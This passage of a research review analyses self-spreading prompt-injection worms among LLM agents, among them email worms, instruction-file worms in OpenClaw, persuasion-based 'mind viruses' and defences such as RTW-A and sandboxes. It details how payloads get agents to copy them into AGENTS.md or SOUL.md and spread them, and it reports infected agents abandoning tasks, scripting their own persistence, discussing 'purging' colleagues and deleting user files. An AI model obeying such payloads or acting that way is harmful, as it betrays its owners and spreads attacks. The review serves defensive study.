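Cohen and colleagues also proposed a defence, which they named the Virtual Donkey after a weapon in the video game *Worms*. It relies on the model having to repeat the payload. The detector compares each email the model writes with each message in its context, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small statistical classifier then decides whether the overlap is suspicious, and if so, the program warns the owner before the email goes out. The check is fast because it doesn't run a language model again.

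The researchers trained the classifier on 7,000 emails and tested it on 3,000 others of the same kind. Their headline result is that it caught every worm and raised a false alarm on 1.5 percent of clean emails, or about one in 66. They obtained this figure by choosing, for the test emails, the level of sensitivity at which the detector missed nothing. They also tested it on unfamiliar material, both at that kind of setting and at the classifier's standard setting:

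| Test emails | Worms caught, standard setting | False alarms, standard setting | False alarms when set to catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| Worm that imposes a cowboy persona | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| Worms with unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
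| Hillary Clinton's emails instead of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The last column shows that the headline result does not carry over to most of the unfamiliar material. There, a detector set to catch every worm would flag between half and nearly nine tenths of clean emails, too many for practical use. The labelling may partly explain this. The researchers counted an email as a worm whenever the payload was in the model's context, even if the model had not copied it. An email without the copied payload has little overlap for the detector to find, and missing it would do no harm.

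At the standard setting the detector did much better, missing 6.4 percent of the worms in the hardest test. A defence against a worm doesn't have to catch everything. If owners acted on every warning, only 6.4 percent of the infected emails would go out, and a worm with an R of 15 would be reduced to an R just below 1. However, one in eight clean emails would trigger a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not test the detector against an attacker who knows how it works and designs a payload to get around it.

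### A message that the models copy

Prompt Infection spreads without a message store. Lee and Tiwari studied applications in which several agents work on a task one after another. The first agent reads an email, a PDF or a web page, and the agents after it plan, summarize, edit and write. A developer might assume that these later agents are safe because only the first one reads outside material.

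The payload tells each agent to drop its task, carry out an instruction suited to its role, and include the whole payload in its output. It can also carry a note that each agent adds information to. In the data-theft tests, one agent read the infected document, another added invented customer records to the note, and a third wrote code to send them to the attacker. In the tests of scams, malware links and false content, the last agent delivered the attacker's message but left out the payload so the user would not see it.

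Lee and Tiwari ran the attacks on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 120 user requests and three kinds of harmful message. For comparison, they used a non-replicating injection, which made the first agent pass an instruction to the second without any instruction for the second to pass it on.

The results depended on how much of each other's messages the agents could see. When every agent saw the full history, replication raised the success rate of the three simpler attacks by about 14 percent with GPT-4o and roughly tripled it with GPT-3.5. But replication wasn't essential, because the shared history already put the injected text in front of every agent. In data theft with more than three agents, the version without replication did 8 percent better on average. Lee and Tiwari attribute this to the extra work of copying the payload, which was added to an already complicated task.

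When each agent saw only the part of the history that came from the agents before it, the self-replicating attacks succeeded about 20 percent less often. In this arrangement, an agent that fails to pass on the payload protects every agent after it. For instance, if each agent passes it on nine times out of ten, the payload survives four handovers only 66 percent of the time. The restriction was much more effective against injection without replication, which rarely got beyond the second agent.

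Self-replicating attacks succeeded more often on GPT-4o than on GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o was better at recognizing them. Among the attacks that failed, GPT-4o had ignored the injected text in 66 percent of cases, against 9 percent for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 frequently tried to obey but copied only part of the payload or took no action, which protected the agents further down the line.

### A town with a memory

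Lee and Tiwari also simulated a small town of 10 to 50 agents running on GPT-4o. In each turn, the agents talked in random pairs. They had no shared memory. Each agent stored its own experiences and retrieved three at a time based on relevance, recency and importance, which a language model rated from 1 to 10. One agent was infected from the start, and the payload could spread only through conversation.

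At first the payload died out after three turns. GPT-4o gave it an average importance of 1.9, so the agents remembered other things instead. Lee and Tiwari then added a line addressed to the rating model, and the average rose to 10. The payload then infected every agent in the town, in about 5 turns with 10 agents and about 11 turns with 50. As in Agent Smith, the number of infected agents grew roughly exponentially, then levelled off as uninfected agents ran out.

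The extra line stopped the agents from forgetting the payload but had no effect on how well they copied it in conversation. In Gu and colleagues' equation, it lowered γ and left β roughly unchanged. Even a prompt that relies on the model for copying may therefore need a memory system to persist between conversations.

### Labelling messages by source

Lee and Tiwari tested a defence they call LLM Tagging. The scaffold starts each message with the name of the agent that wrote it, so the next model can tell the message apart from the user's request. On its own, tagging lowered the attacks' success rate by only 5 percent, and the model can still mistake a labelled message for an instruction.

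Labels worked much better in combination with other measures:

- Marking, which inserts a special symbol into text written by agents, stopped every attack at first. Lee and Tiwari then devised a counterattack, after which 76 percent succeeded. With labels added, none did.
- An explicit instruction never to change the user's instructions, together with labels, left 3 percent.
- Wrapping the agents' messages between repetitions of the user's instructions allowed nearly all attacks when used alone, and 16 percent with labels.

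The researchers wrote the payloads behind these figures by hand, and they point out that payloads generated by an algorithm have got past defences of this kind. Another reason for caution is that the marking defence looked perfect until someone tried to defeat it. Lee and Tiwari tested only GPT models in full, although early trials on Claude suggested similar weaknesses.

### What follows from who does the copying

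The three attacks differ in what each defence can do about them:

| | Agent Smith | Morris II | Prompt Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What puts the payload in front of the next agent | The rule that saves every discussed picture | An email in which the model has repeated the payload | A message in which the model has repeated the payload |
| What preserves it inside an agent | The image album | The store of past emails | Nothing in an assembly line; the agent's memory in the town |
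| Must the model obey for it to spread? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can copying errors end the chain? | Only if the storage alters images | Yes | Yes |

When the storage system does the copying, training a model to refuse harmful requests can reduce harmful outputs but doesn't slow the spread. To slow it, a developer would have to change the scaffold, for example by no longer saving every picture that an agent receives. The Virtual Donkey would not help, because the model's output contains no copy to detect.

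When a model does the copying, a more capable one is more likely to recognize the payload as an attack, but it also copies the payload more accurately if it obeys. In the 2024 tests, the second effect was sometimes larger, as with GPT-4o. Developers have since improved both skills, so those tests don't show which effect is larger in current models.

### Later tests

*Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) repeated the Morris II attack on Falcon3, an open model released nine months after the original worm, and found that it still worked. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that such attacks persist because agent worms exploit instruction following, the ability that makes agents useful, so no patch can remove the weakness. This is probably right about a single model, but defences can still bring R, the average number of agents that each infected agent infects, below 1.

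*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested 14 ways of injecting instructions into a system of six agents, and 31.2 percent of attempts succeeded. Four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2 percent. If the success rate of every hop of a worm fell in the same proportion, R would fall to about a seventh. In Gu and colleagues' example, that would have taken R from 4 to below 1, which is low enough to stop an outbreak.

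*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports that where a text enters the context largely determines whether an attacker can use it. It also reports that reading can be more dangerous for an agent than writing, whereas conventional security concentrates on who may change a file. The 2024 experiments had missed both findings.

Both findings make instruction files attractive to an attacker, because the scaffold loads them into the prompt at the start of every session. In *AgentWorm* (2026), the payload causes the agent to copy it into such a file, and the agents check each copy word by word to limit the errors a model introduces.

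## 2025 to spring 2026: worms that write themselves into instruction files

Morris II, the 2024 email worm, could act only when a search of old messages retrieved it. Agents load instruction files into their context at every session, whatever the task, so a payload in one of these files can act without a search and can outlast the session in which it arrived.

Developers who use coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex write a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to tell the assistant how to handle a project, and the scaffold loads it automatically as system context, as *Workspace Topology as an Attack Vector in Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) describes. Some of the text comes from strangers, since developers may import ready-made rule files, prompts and add-ons from the internet, according to *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (2026).

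Being in an instruction file also gives a payload more authority. When a stranger's message first arrives, the context shows that it came from a stranger. Once the agent copies the message into its instruction file, the scaffold presents it in the next session as one of the owner's standing instructions, and nothing in the context shows where it came from.

The extra time matters just as much. Suppose an infected agent meets two clean agents per session, and each has a 40 percent chance of catching the payload. If the infection ends with the session, the reproduction number R is 2 × 0.4, or 0.8, and the outbreak dies out. If the payload stays in an instruction file for ten sessions before the owner notices it, R is 10 × 0.8, or 8.

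### A test virus for coding assistants

*AgentHopper*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, describes the best-documented self-spreading injection of 2025. The injection, also called AgentHopper, was a test virus that targeted the coding assistants GitHub Copilot, Amp Code, Amazon Q Developer and AWS Kiro. It spread through Git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep a project's code and history.

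1. An assistant reads injected text in a repository, and the text gets it to download and run a small program.
2. The program finds other repositories that the developer works on, adds the injected text to them and uploads the changes.
3. Another developer downloads one of those repositories, and that developer's assistant reads the text.

The text held separate instructions for each assistant, because each had a different flaw. In three of the four, the attack made the assistant edit its own configuration file. An ordinary program then copied the text, so every copy was exact. But the virus depended on these software flaws, and the vendors have since fixed all of them. The program also needed its author's approval before it changed a repository, so it never spread freely. In the same year, *Prompts Gone Viral* (Yeung, 2025) discussed viruses for code assistants, using the AI code editor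 Cursor as the setting.

### OpenClaw and its files

AgentWorm, from March 2026, needs no software flaw. It targets OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers. OpenClaw can run commands, browse the web and manage files, and it connects to more than 50 messaging platforms. OpenClaw's own usage data showed over 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

Each copy keeps a folder of plain text files. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, and AGENTS.md contains its working rules and the steps it takes at the start of a session. Other files hold its memories. An owner can also install skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Skills are packages of instructions and code for particular tasks. ClawHub automatically scans them for malware but doesn't require anyone to review them.

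OpenClaw puts all these files into the system prompt without checking who wrote them. The model tends to give AGENTS.md and SOUL.md the most weight, skills less and memories the least, but nothing enforces this order. A skill can contain an instruction to copy its text into AGENTS.md, and if the agent complies, the model will tend to give that text more weight than it did before. With the default settings, the model alone decides whether to make such an edit. Many owners also write rules that encourage the agent to act without asking first.

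### Three phases and three routes

*AgentWorm* assumes an attacker who can post in a channel that agents read, publish a skill and put up a web page, but can't touch any agent's files. The infection has three phases:

1. In the persistence phase, a message persuades an agent to add the payload to AGENTS.md. The payload goes into two places, the list of startup steps and the rules for conversations with others.
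2. In the execution phase, the agent starts a new session, reads the file and carries out the harmful instruction in the payload.
3. In the propagation phase, the agent passes the payload on in the channels it shares with other agents, as its own rules now tell it to.

According to the researchers, the agent reasons coherently in the first phase and concludes that the edit is a legitimate update, because it can't tell its owner's instructions from those of anyone else in the channel. The researchers therefore don't regard this phase as a jailbreak.

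The payload can travel by three routes. The infected agent can share a link to a web page, and the next agent fetches the page and copies its text. The infected agent can also recommend a skill whose setup instructions include the edit. Or it can send the payload itself as a message, and the two agents then compare their copies.

Only the direct message is self-contained. The other two routes rely on a page or package the attacker has put online, much as the infected assistants in *Share-Borne AI Virus* relied on the attacker's server. If the web host removed the page, or ClawHub removed the skill, infected agents would keep recommending something that no longer existed.

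### What the trials measured

The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on a private network. They paired each of the three routes with each of three harmful instructions, which were to collect details about the computer, to waste its resources, and to fetch further orders from a web address. They tried each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials. A trial counted as a success only if all three phases worked.

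The attack success rate was 63 percent overall and ranged from 40 percent with Kimi-K2.5 to 84 percent with MiniMax-M2.5. Some models often refused to run the harmful instruction even after they had saved it in their own files.

Skills were the most effective route, at 82 percent. Installing a skill normally involves following setup instructions, so an edit to AGENTS.md looks like part of the installation. The figure may understate the difficulty, though. In the study's first version, titled *ClawWorm*, the test scripts put the skill packages in place beforehand. An agent in real use would first have to decide to install one.

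According to the first version, the researchers detected the third phase by announcing a new member in a fresh channel and examining what the infected agent wrote. They counted a message as propagation if it contained exact keywords or matched the payload only in meaning. The main trials therefore show only that an infected agent tried to pass something on. Separate multi-hop tests examined whether the next agent became infected.

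In a small test for *ClawWorm*, the researchers restarted three infected agents five times each. The payload was still in the instruction file after every restart, and the agents carried it out again in 12 of the 15 sessions.

The weakness extends beyond OpenClaw. A separate team developed Hermes Agent, which has additional security mechanisms, but the researchers infected it at comparable rates after adapting the payloads.

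### Why a rewritten text decays

The researchers let the worm pass from agent to agent for up to five hops. In the current version of the study, the mean chain length ranged from 3.0 to 4.8 hops. If every hop had the same chance of success, a mean of 3.0 would correspond to about 83 percent per hop, and a mean of 4.8 to about 99 percent. Because of the five-hop limit, the tests don't show how much further the more successful chains would have gone.

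*ClawWorm* gave different figures. In that version, three of five chains reached the limit, 20 of 22 attempted hops succeeded, and the mean was 4.0 successful hops per chain. All the chains used the direct message and the MiniMax model.

The researchers found that the payload changed as it spread. For the first two hops, it stayed exact or nearly exact. It read like an order from a coordinator and spelled out the change to make. From the third hop on, it read more like a suggestion from a colleague. The instructions had become vague or disappeared, and parts of the payload had turned into a summary.

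As in the 2024 attacks that relied on a model for copying, each agent rewrites the message and may shorten, soften or leave out whatever seems unimportant. The losses add up because each agent can't restore details that the previous one dropped, and may drop more.

Text in a file doesn't decay this way. On the web and skill routes, each new agent fetches the original, so the fifth agent gets the same text as the first. With direct messages, the payload stays unchanged in an infected agent's instruction file however often the agent restarts, and it can decay only when the agent writes it out for another agent.

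In *ClawWorm*, all ten attempts in the first two hops succeeded, as did ten of the twelve in later hops. The measured drop is slight, and two failures are too few to show that attempts in later hops were less likely to succeed.

### A projected epidemic

The four-model version of the study used these success rates to project an epidemic. It assumed 40,000 agents, each meeting five others per cycle of interaction. With MiniMax-M2.5, an infected agent would at first infect 5 × 0.84, or 4.2, others per cycle. Nearly every agent would be infected after about five cycles.

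A smooth growth curve with these numbers gives the same result. The curve lets an agent infect others the moment it catches the payload, which makes a big difference at this speed. If a newly infected agent has to wait until the next cycle, as an agent that must restart first might, the outbreak takes about eight cycles:

| Cycle | Infected agents, smooth curve | Infected agents, new cases wait one cycle |
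|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 67 | 5 |
| 2 | 4,000 | 27 |
| 3 | 35,200 | 140 |
| 4 | 39,900 | 720 |
| 5 | 40,000 | 3,600 |
| 6 | 40,000 | 15,100 |
| 7 | 40,000 | 34,900 |
| 8 | 40,000 | 39,900 |

The study calls 4.2 the reproduction number, but that figure counts only the infections an agent causes in one cycle, and in this projection agents stay infected forever. Every agent is therefore eventually infected, even if each meets only one other per cycle and 64.5 percent of contacts succeed. That gives 0.645 infections per cycle, which would be too few to sustain an outbreak if each infection lasted only one cycle.

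The current version adds recovery to the model, so owners can clean up infected agents. R is then the number of new infections per cycle times the average number of cycles an infection lasts. In the slow case, the outbreak dies out if infections last less than about one and a half cycles. With MiniMax and five contacts, owners would have to act within a quarter of a cycle to stop the outbreak.

The projection's least realistic assumption is that agents mix evenly. In each cycle, every infected agent meets five agents drawn from the whole population, while real agents mostly meet the same ones. If each agent belonged to a single group chat with five others, the worm would infect at most six agents. If each belonged to two such groups, the worm could spread beyond the first, but each newly infected agent could pass it to only five new agents, those in its other group, however many cycles went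 by. A large public channel has the opposite effect. A single post on Moltbook, a social network for agents, could reach far more than five readers.

The other assumption is that every contact has the same chance of success. An agent that has refused once may well refuse again, since its model and rules haven't changed. Each contact in the *ClawWorm* trials also allowed the infected agent up to three attempts, with up to four turns of conversation in each, in a channel with no other traffic. The researchers expect a worm to spread more slowly in a real channel, where other messages would compete for the agent's attention, people might notice a strange request, and some owners would have changed the default settings.

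The success rate may leave out some spread, because a trial counted as a failure if the harmful instruction didn't work, even if the agent passed on the payload. In 13 of the 180 trials in *ClawWorm*, the agent spread the payload without carrying out the harmful part. Kimi-K2.5's 40 percent may understate its contribution to an outbreak for the same reason.

Real outbreaks would probably be slower and patchier than the projection, but they could still persist, because an infection that lasts for weeks can make up for a low chance of spreading at each contact.

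### Rules, blocked commands and a sandbox

The researchers tested three kinds of defence. The first added rules to the agents' prompts, taken from advice that OpenClaw users had published. The best of these reduced the success rate from 65 to 37 percent. That would end an outbreak only if an infected agent met fewer than three clean agents before its owner cleaned it up.

OpenClaw also has built-in controls that restrict which commands an agent can run. These controls stopped the harmful instructions from working, but the payload remained in the instruction file and the agents still passed it on. An owner who saw the commands fail might conclude that the agent was safe even though it was still infecting others.

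The third defence was a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can change. It reduced the success rate to zero because it kept the payload out of the instruction file.

The researchers then looked at configurations that OpenClaw users had made public. None had the sandbox switched on, and none restricted commands. People who publish their settings may differ from other users, so some users probably did have these defences on, but they were clearly far from standard.

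Reports from users help explain why. The researchers found 14 complaints on GitHub about failures in the system that asks owners to approve commands. One owner chose to always allow a harmless command and unknowingly gave the agent permission to run any command. Another spent 20 to 30 minutes a day on approvals and then loosened the settings. *AgentWorm* therefore recommends that OpenClaw ship with the sandbox on, so that owners are protected unless they choose to turn it off. The researchers reported the weaknesses to the OpenClaw team before submitting the study.

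### Searching the source code for places to hide

AgentWorm's designers chose AGENTS.md by studying one program. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, from May 2026, automates the search for carriers, which are files or other stored text whose contents can persist and later re-enter a model's context. Carriers include instruction files, memories, daily notes, task lists and cached summaries.

The search tool works on an agent's source code:

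1. It builds a map of the code that shows which parts call which others, where the program reads and writes files, and where it assembles prompts.
2. It follows the contents of each file through the map to see whether they can reach the model.
3. It ranks the carriers it finds, mainly by where their text enters the context. It also considers whether the program reads the file automatically, whether it summarizes the text first, and whether several agents share the file.

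The researchers ran the tool on three open-source agent frameworks, whose names they withheld while the developers worked on fixes. The tool found 31 carriers. Five enter the context through the system prompt and 26 through the user prompt, where the owner's requests normally appear.

Models followed payloads in the user prompt more often than those in the system prompt. The researchers suggest this is because models treat the user prompt as a direct request and the system prompt as background, and because the user prompt comes last, just before the model answers. But the difference could come from the kind of file as much as from its position, since the files in the user prompt include task lists, which a model is meant to act on, while the system prompt contains descriptions of the agent's identity and policies. The paper describes the rates only as "high" and "lower", so readers can't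 judge the size of the effect.

The most useful carrier for a worm was the file that the model receives at every heartbeat, a scheduled turn in which an agent checks, without being asked, whether it has anything to do. If that file contains a payload, the agent may post the payload in a message to a shared channel, where another agent reads it and saves it in one of its own files. Nobody has to open a message or restart anything. If heartbeats are 30 minutes apart and each agent passes the payload on at its next one, three hops take at most an hour and a half.

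In the tests, a single message started a three-hop chain in each framework. Another three-hop chain crossed from one framework to another through a shared channel, with no changes to the payload. The payload also spread from an agent that could only edit files and send messages to one that could run commands, which used its greater permissions to carry out the attacker's instructions.

The researchers also built a system of three language models to make payloads more durable. One model proposes a payload, another rewrites it as agents do when they summarize or paraphrase, and the third checks what survived. Payloads from this system kept more of their purpose after rewriting than ordinary ones did, though strong compression still damaged exact wording. Defenders therefore can't rely on the decay seen in AgentWorm's chains to stop an attacker who prepares for it.

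These results show that such attacks are possible but are little evidence of how often they would work. The paper reports a success rate of 100 percent with both models it tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash, without stating the number of trials. Both models are small and were behind the best available by May 2026. Most of the other results appear only as ticks in a table.

One of those tables bears on the sandbox result in *AgentWorm*. The researchers took permissions away from agents in one of the frameworks and recorded what the payload could still do:

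| The agent may | Payload persists | Payload spreads |
|---|---|---|
| Write files and send messages | Yes | Yes |
| Write files only | Yes | No |
| Send messages only | No | Yes |
| Do neither | No | No |

An agent that can't write files may therefore still pass on the payload during the session in which it reads it. AgentWorm's trials would have missed this because they counted an infection only if the payload had reached the instruction file, so any sandbox that protects the file would bring the score to zero. A sandbox probably stops AgentWorm itself, since its payload keeps the instruction to spread in that file. A payload designed to spread within a single session might get through, but its R would be lower because each infection would be short.

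### Keeping written text from coming back

Taking away both permissions leaves an agent that can do very little. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* proposes a defence, RTW-A, that controls the order of events instead. Its target is a sequence of three:

tainted write → exposed read → high-risk action

A write is tainted if the text comes from an untrusted source or from a model that has read one. A read is exposed if the text reaches a model or another component that can act on it. RTW-A allows opaque reads, such as when a program checks a file's format and reports only "valid" or "invalid". High-risk actions include sending messages, running commands and changing trusted memory.

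RTW-A breaks the sequence in different places for different kinds of text:

- The agent can't edit files that define its identity and basic rules. They change only through a trusted update from outside.
- Once tainted text has gone into an ordinary file, the agent can't load that file into its context while it still has the power to take high-risk actions.
- New memories go into a waiting area. The runtime, the software that runs the agent, promotes a memory only if it fits a fixed format, and it rejects commands and standing instructions.
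- After the agent reads an email, a web page or another agent's message, the runtime blocks high-risk actions or asks for approval. The block stays until the runtime resets the context or a check outside the model clears the text.

The model never has to judge whether a text is an attack. Even if the payload leads the model to propose forwarding it to every contact, the runtime will block the forwarding.

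The paper proves in two cases that no payload can complete the sequence under these rules. If the payload comes back through a file, someone must have written it there first, and the runtime blocks the read. If it comes directly from outside, there was no earlier write to detect, so the runtime allows the read and blocks any high-risk action afterwards. Anything the model writes in the meantime counts as tainted, so one of the two cases also covers it.

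The conclusion follows almost directly from the rules, so whether it holds depends mostly on the assumptions. The runtime must monitor every read and every high-risk action. It must keep the taint labels across sessions, even if a file is renamed. It must start from files known to be clean, and the model must have no influence over removing a label. An agent with direct access to a computer's files could bypass the runtime, and the paper notes that such a system would need further enforcement by the operating system.

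In tests on one framework, RTW-A blocked every attack that the researchers had demonstrated, though none was designed to defeat it. The researchers also report that it did not disrupt normal work, but they give no measurements, and the claim is hard to accept for many agents. An email assistant, for example, has to read messages from strangers and then send replies, which is the combination that RTW-A restricts. The runtime could ask the owner to approve each reply, but then the guarantee would depend on the owner's attention, and OpenClaw users were already abandoning approvals because they took too long.

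The rules also leave a gap, because they let an agent write ordinary documents after reading untrusted text. Forbidding this would make the agent useless for office work. The prankster's sentence in the street-party example could therefore pass from one document to the next, since the neighbours send the documents themselves. It could keep spreading without any agent taking a high-risk action, until it reached an agent without these protections.

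## August and September 2026: spread by persuasion and injections found by automated attackers

RTW-A blocks risky actions after an agent has read untrusted text, so the model never has to judge whether the text is an attack. Two pieces of work from August and September 2026 concern how well models make that judgment. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) built payloads that spread when one agent persuades another to adopt them, then stopped nearly all of them with a one-paragraph warning. A month later, OpenAI disclosed that automated attackers had found injections that its models copied into emails and files, and said it would train future models to resist them.

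Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. This is slightly broader than a self-replicating prompt, because the text can change completely as it spreads.

### A team of coding agents

The first setting imitated a software team. Six agents took jobs from a common queue, worked on one shared, isolated computer for 30 turns each and could send each other private messages. The researchers infected one agent from the start by giving it a system prompt that contained a belief and an urge to spread it. Its only tool was messaging.

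They tried two harmless beliefs, concern for AI welfare and concern for whales. They also tried two they call misaligned, the supremacy of one country (China, the United States or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over people.

An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the belief at the end. Before the last turn, the scaffold notified each agent that it would soon wipe the context, which gave the agent a reason to write down what mattered to it. Another language model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection. The researchers also tried scoring the agents' behaviour and questioning them afterwards, but found the results too noisy. The memory file is an imperfect measure too, because the agents were instructed to log teammates' ideas there. One GPT-5.4 memory file printed as an example in the study reads more like notes on a debate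 than a sign that the agent had adopted the belief.

It is hard to guess which prompts will spread, so the researchers used an evolutionary search to find them. The language model Kimi K2.5 wrote variations on a pool of prompts. The researchers tested each one four times on a team of agents, kept those that spread best and repeated the process, usually for nine generations. The misaligned beliefs never spread on Claude Haiku 4.5, so the researchers ran the search for those only on Gemini 3 Flash.

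The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but infected no agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Concern for AI welfare spread on every model except DeepSeek, whose agents failed to write to their memory at all, probably because they lacked the skill.

The shape of the network mattered as much as the belief. In most tests, the infected agent could message all five others. In a second arrangement, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Infection rates were low in this arrangement because the middle agent usually failed to pass the belief on. Much of the spread in the first arrangement therefore came directly from the one agent that the researchers had infected by hand.

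Infected teams changed what they worked on. A team of Haiku agents wrote code for translating whale calls and planned to contact marine biologists, but had no email. Gemini agents that had adopted AI supremacy abandoned their tasks and wrote scripts to restore the text if someone removed it, or to copy it into other files. Some discussed "purging" colleagues who hadn't joined, including in pairs where both agents had started uninfected. Potentially more harmful actions were rare. In one of 20 trials, an agent sent a command to a cloud provider's internal service for configuring machines, but the command had no effect outside the experiment.

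### A chain of agents that forget

The second setting tests whether a payload can outlast the conversation in which it arrived. Each agent has its own computer, an empty memory file and a SOUL.md file like OpenClaw's, both of which it can edit. Two agents meet, take ten turns each and may exchange messages. The scaffold then wipes their contexts. A newly infected agent goes on to meet clean agents, and only its own files can carry the payload into those meetings.

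A successful payload would soon infect too many agents to simulate, so the researchers ran a fixed number of meetings at each hop, usually 20, divided evenly among the agents infected at the previous hop. The share of meetings that produce a new infection is an estimate of p, the chance of transmission per meeting. An outbreak grows if each infected agent meets more than 1/p clean agents.

Payloads bred on the coding team did poorly here. The AI supremacy and German dominance payloads failed at the first meeting, and the whale payload lasted only a few hops. Three others survived all ten hops, but the infected agents showed little of the original belief when the researchers questioned them.

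The researchers then evolved new payloads on the chain itself and scored them on how well the belief survived. Some payloads kept the belief mostly intact for ten hops. With others, the belief faded while the infection rate stayed steady. One payload about American dominance began as loyalty to American technology and ended as concern for the Linux servers the agents ran on. Agents retold the message in their own words, usually in a milder form, and mixed it with the advice on being helpful already in their SOUL.md files.

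The payloads that lasted contained an instruction to copy at least part of their text word for word. The breeding process had produced text that works like a quine, a program that prints its own source code. Gemini 3 Flash often overwrote SOUL.md with the payload. Haiku did so less often and usually saved the text in separate files. No misaligned belief spread through the chain with Haiku either.

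### Payloads that ask for an action

Papadopoulos and colleagues also bred four payloads that make an agent take a specific action. One creates a text file advertising a cryptocurrency. The other three secretly change how the agent's version-control program marks files, run an installation script from an unknown source, and delete files from a user's home directory, respectively. All four spread on both Haiku and Gemini 3 Flash. A fifth, meant to steal secrets, never spread on Haiku.

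Haiku rejected talk of AI supremacy but accepted a payload that deletes a user's files, because the payload presented the deletion as tidying up a shared machine. The study found that harmful payloads generally spread less well than harmless ones, and this case suggests that spread depends on how harmful a payload looks to the model.

The researchers recorded why transmission failed:

| Where the infected agent kept the payload | Share of later meetings | Clean agent became infected | Infected agent didn't pass it on | Clean agent didn't take it up |
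|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, put there by the researchers (first agent only) | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| SOUL.md, put there by the agent | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

After the first hop, about half of all meetings produced a new infection, so an infected agent would need to meet more than two clean ones for an outbreak to grow. That rate applies to the most successful payloads from a long search, because the researchers kept only those that had survived five hops.

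The bottom row supports the earlier finding that instruction files make good carriers. When the payload was in another file, the agent often overlooked it on waking or ignored the instruction to spread it. When these agents did try to spread it, they still succeeded more than half the time. The comparison isn't controlled, though, because the agents chose where to save the text, and those that kept it out of SOUL.md may have been more doubtful about it from the start.

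An infected agent could persuade its partner openly. In one exchange about the cryptocurrency payload, the infected agent said it had found a strange protocol in its files, admitted that the text used pressure, and offered to show it. The partner asked to see all of it, praised its honesty and saved the text in SOUL.md.

Copies sometimes changed anyway. All four payloads survived runs of 20 hops, and some of the altered versions infected more agents than the originals in tests of 50 meetings each. Agents had softened commands or added the names of agents that had carried the text before. With several versions compared and so few meetings for each, the best one may have led partly by luck. Still, these runs suggest that rewriting can occasionally strengthen a payload, whereas AgentWorm's chains had suggested that it only weakens one.

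### Which agents are vulnerable

More capable models were not reliably safer against the action payloads. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku, a smaller model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune, and even when the researchers put the payload in its SOUL.md, it deleted the text and warned its partner. Gemini 3.1 Pro was very resistant, but less so when its SOUL.md was otherwise blank. Sonnet and Gemini both objected to the copying itself, and the researchers couldn't breed even a harmless action payload that worked on Sonnet. Yet Sonnet agents on the coding team had picked up a concern for AI welfare from a colleague. A model that refuses to spread text demanding to be copied may therefore still pick up an idea from conversation.

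The agent's situation made a difference too:

- Agents with a blank SOUL.md caught payloads more easily than those with OpenClaw's default text.
- Agents with a coding task spread payloads less, mainly because infected agents got absorbed in their project files and forgot to pass the payload on.
- A detailed personality gave no reliable protection. An agent with a pirate persona installed the unknown program and promised, in pirate English, to hand the payload on.
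- Agents were much more suspicious when the scaffold presented their partner as a contact from a social network.

The last result also held in a fuller test, for which the researchers built a private imitation of Moltbook, the social network for agents. There, a payload had to spread through public posts. Even after extensive breeding, no payload infected an agent at the second hop. Other posts competed for attention, and infected agents reposted only a diluted version of the payload, mixed with philosophical musings from the site. One hybrid did better. It got an agent to run a script that overwrote SOUL.md with an exact copy of the payload. With Gemini 3 Flash, about 60 percent of attempts completed one hop. Haiku resisted this payload as well.

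### The "viral persona"

Many of the bred payloads share an odd style, whatever belief they carry. They contain references to resonance and echoes, science-fiction-style announcements of protocols, and passages that call the agent a "node" or a carrier of memory. Infected agents then adopt the same style. Papadopoulos and colleagues call this a viral persona and tried to find out whether it helps a payload spread.

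They first looked at where the style comes from. If breeding had favoured it, it should be more common among successful payloads than among new ones that no one has tested. The researchers had Kimi K2.5 write new payloads from two requests, the original and a more neutral version that avoided hints such as the name SOUL.md. They compared these with payloads that had spread well:

| Theme | New, neutral request | New, original request | Spread well |
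|---|---|---|---|
| Resonance, waves, echoes | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Protocols and order | 99% | 85% | 93% |
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Imitation engineering language | 75% | 36% | 45% |
| Science-fiction "nodes" | 85% | 86% | 79% |
| A coming convergence | 45% | 50% | 14% |

Most of the themes were present before selection began, and the language of convergence then became rarer. The researchers therefore attribute the style largely to the model that wrote the payloads, and they found the same style in most of the other models they tried.

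This leaves open whether the style also helps payloads work. When the researchers had a model rewrite payloads without it, the misaligned beliefs usually spread less well, the harmless ones were weakened less, and the action payloads did about as well as before. One belief, American dominance, spread better without the style. Breeding payloads from scratch with the themes forbidden also produced ones that worked, so the style isn't necessary.

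The researchers also tested two open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. They measured how the models' internal activity differed between themed and plain prompts, then added that difference to their activity as they ran. The models contacted other agents more often, as one would expect if they associate the style with spreading ideas. But the themed prompts may also have contained stronger appeals to spread, which would produce the same effect. Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that the style helps somewhat, but do not explain why models make the association.

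### One paragraph of warning

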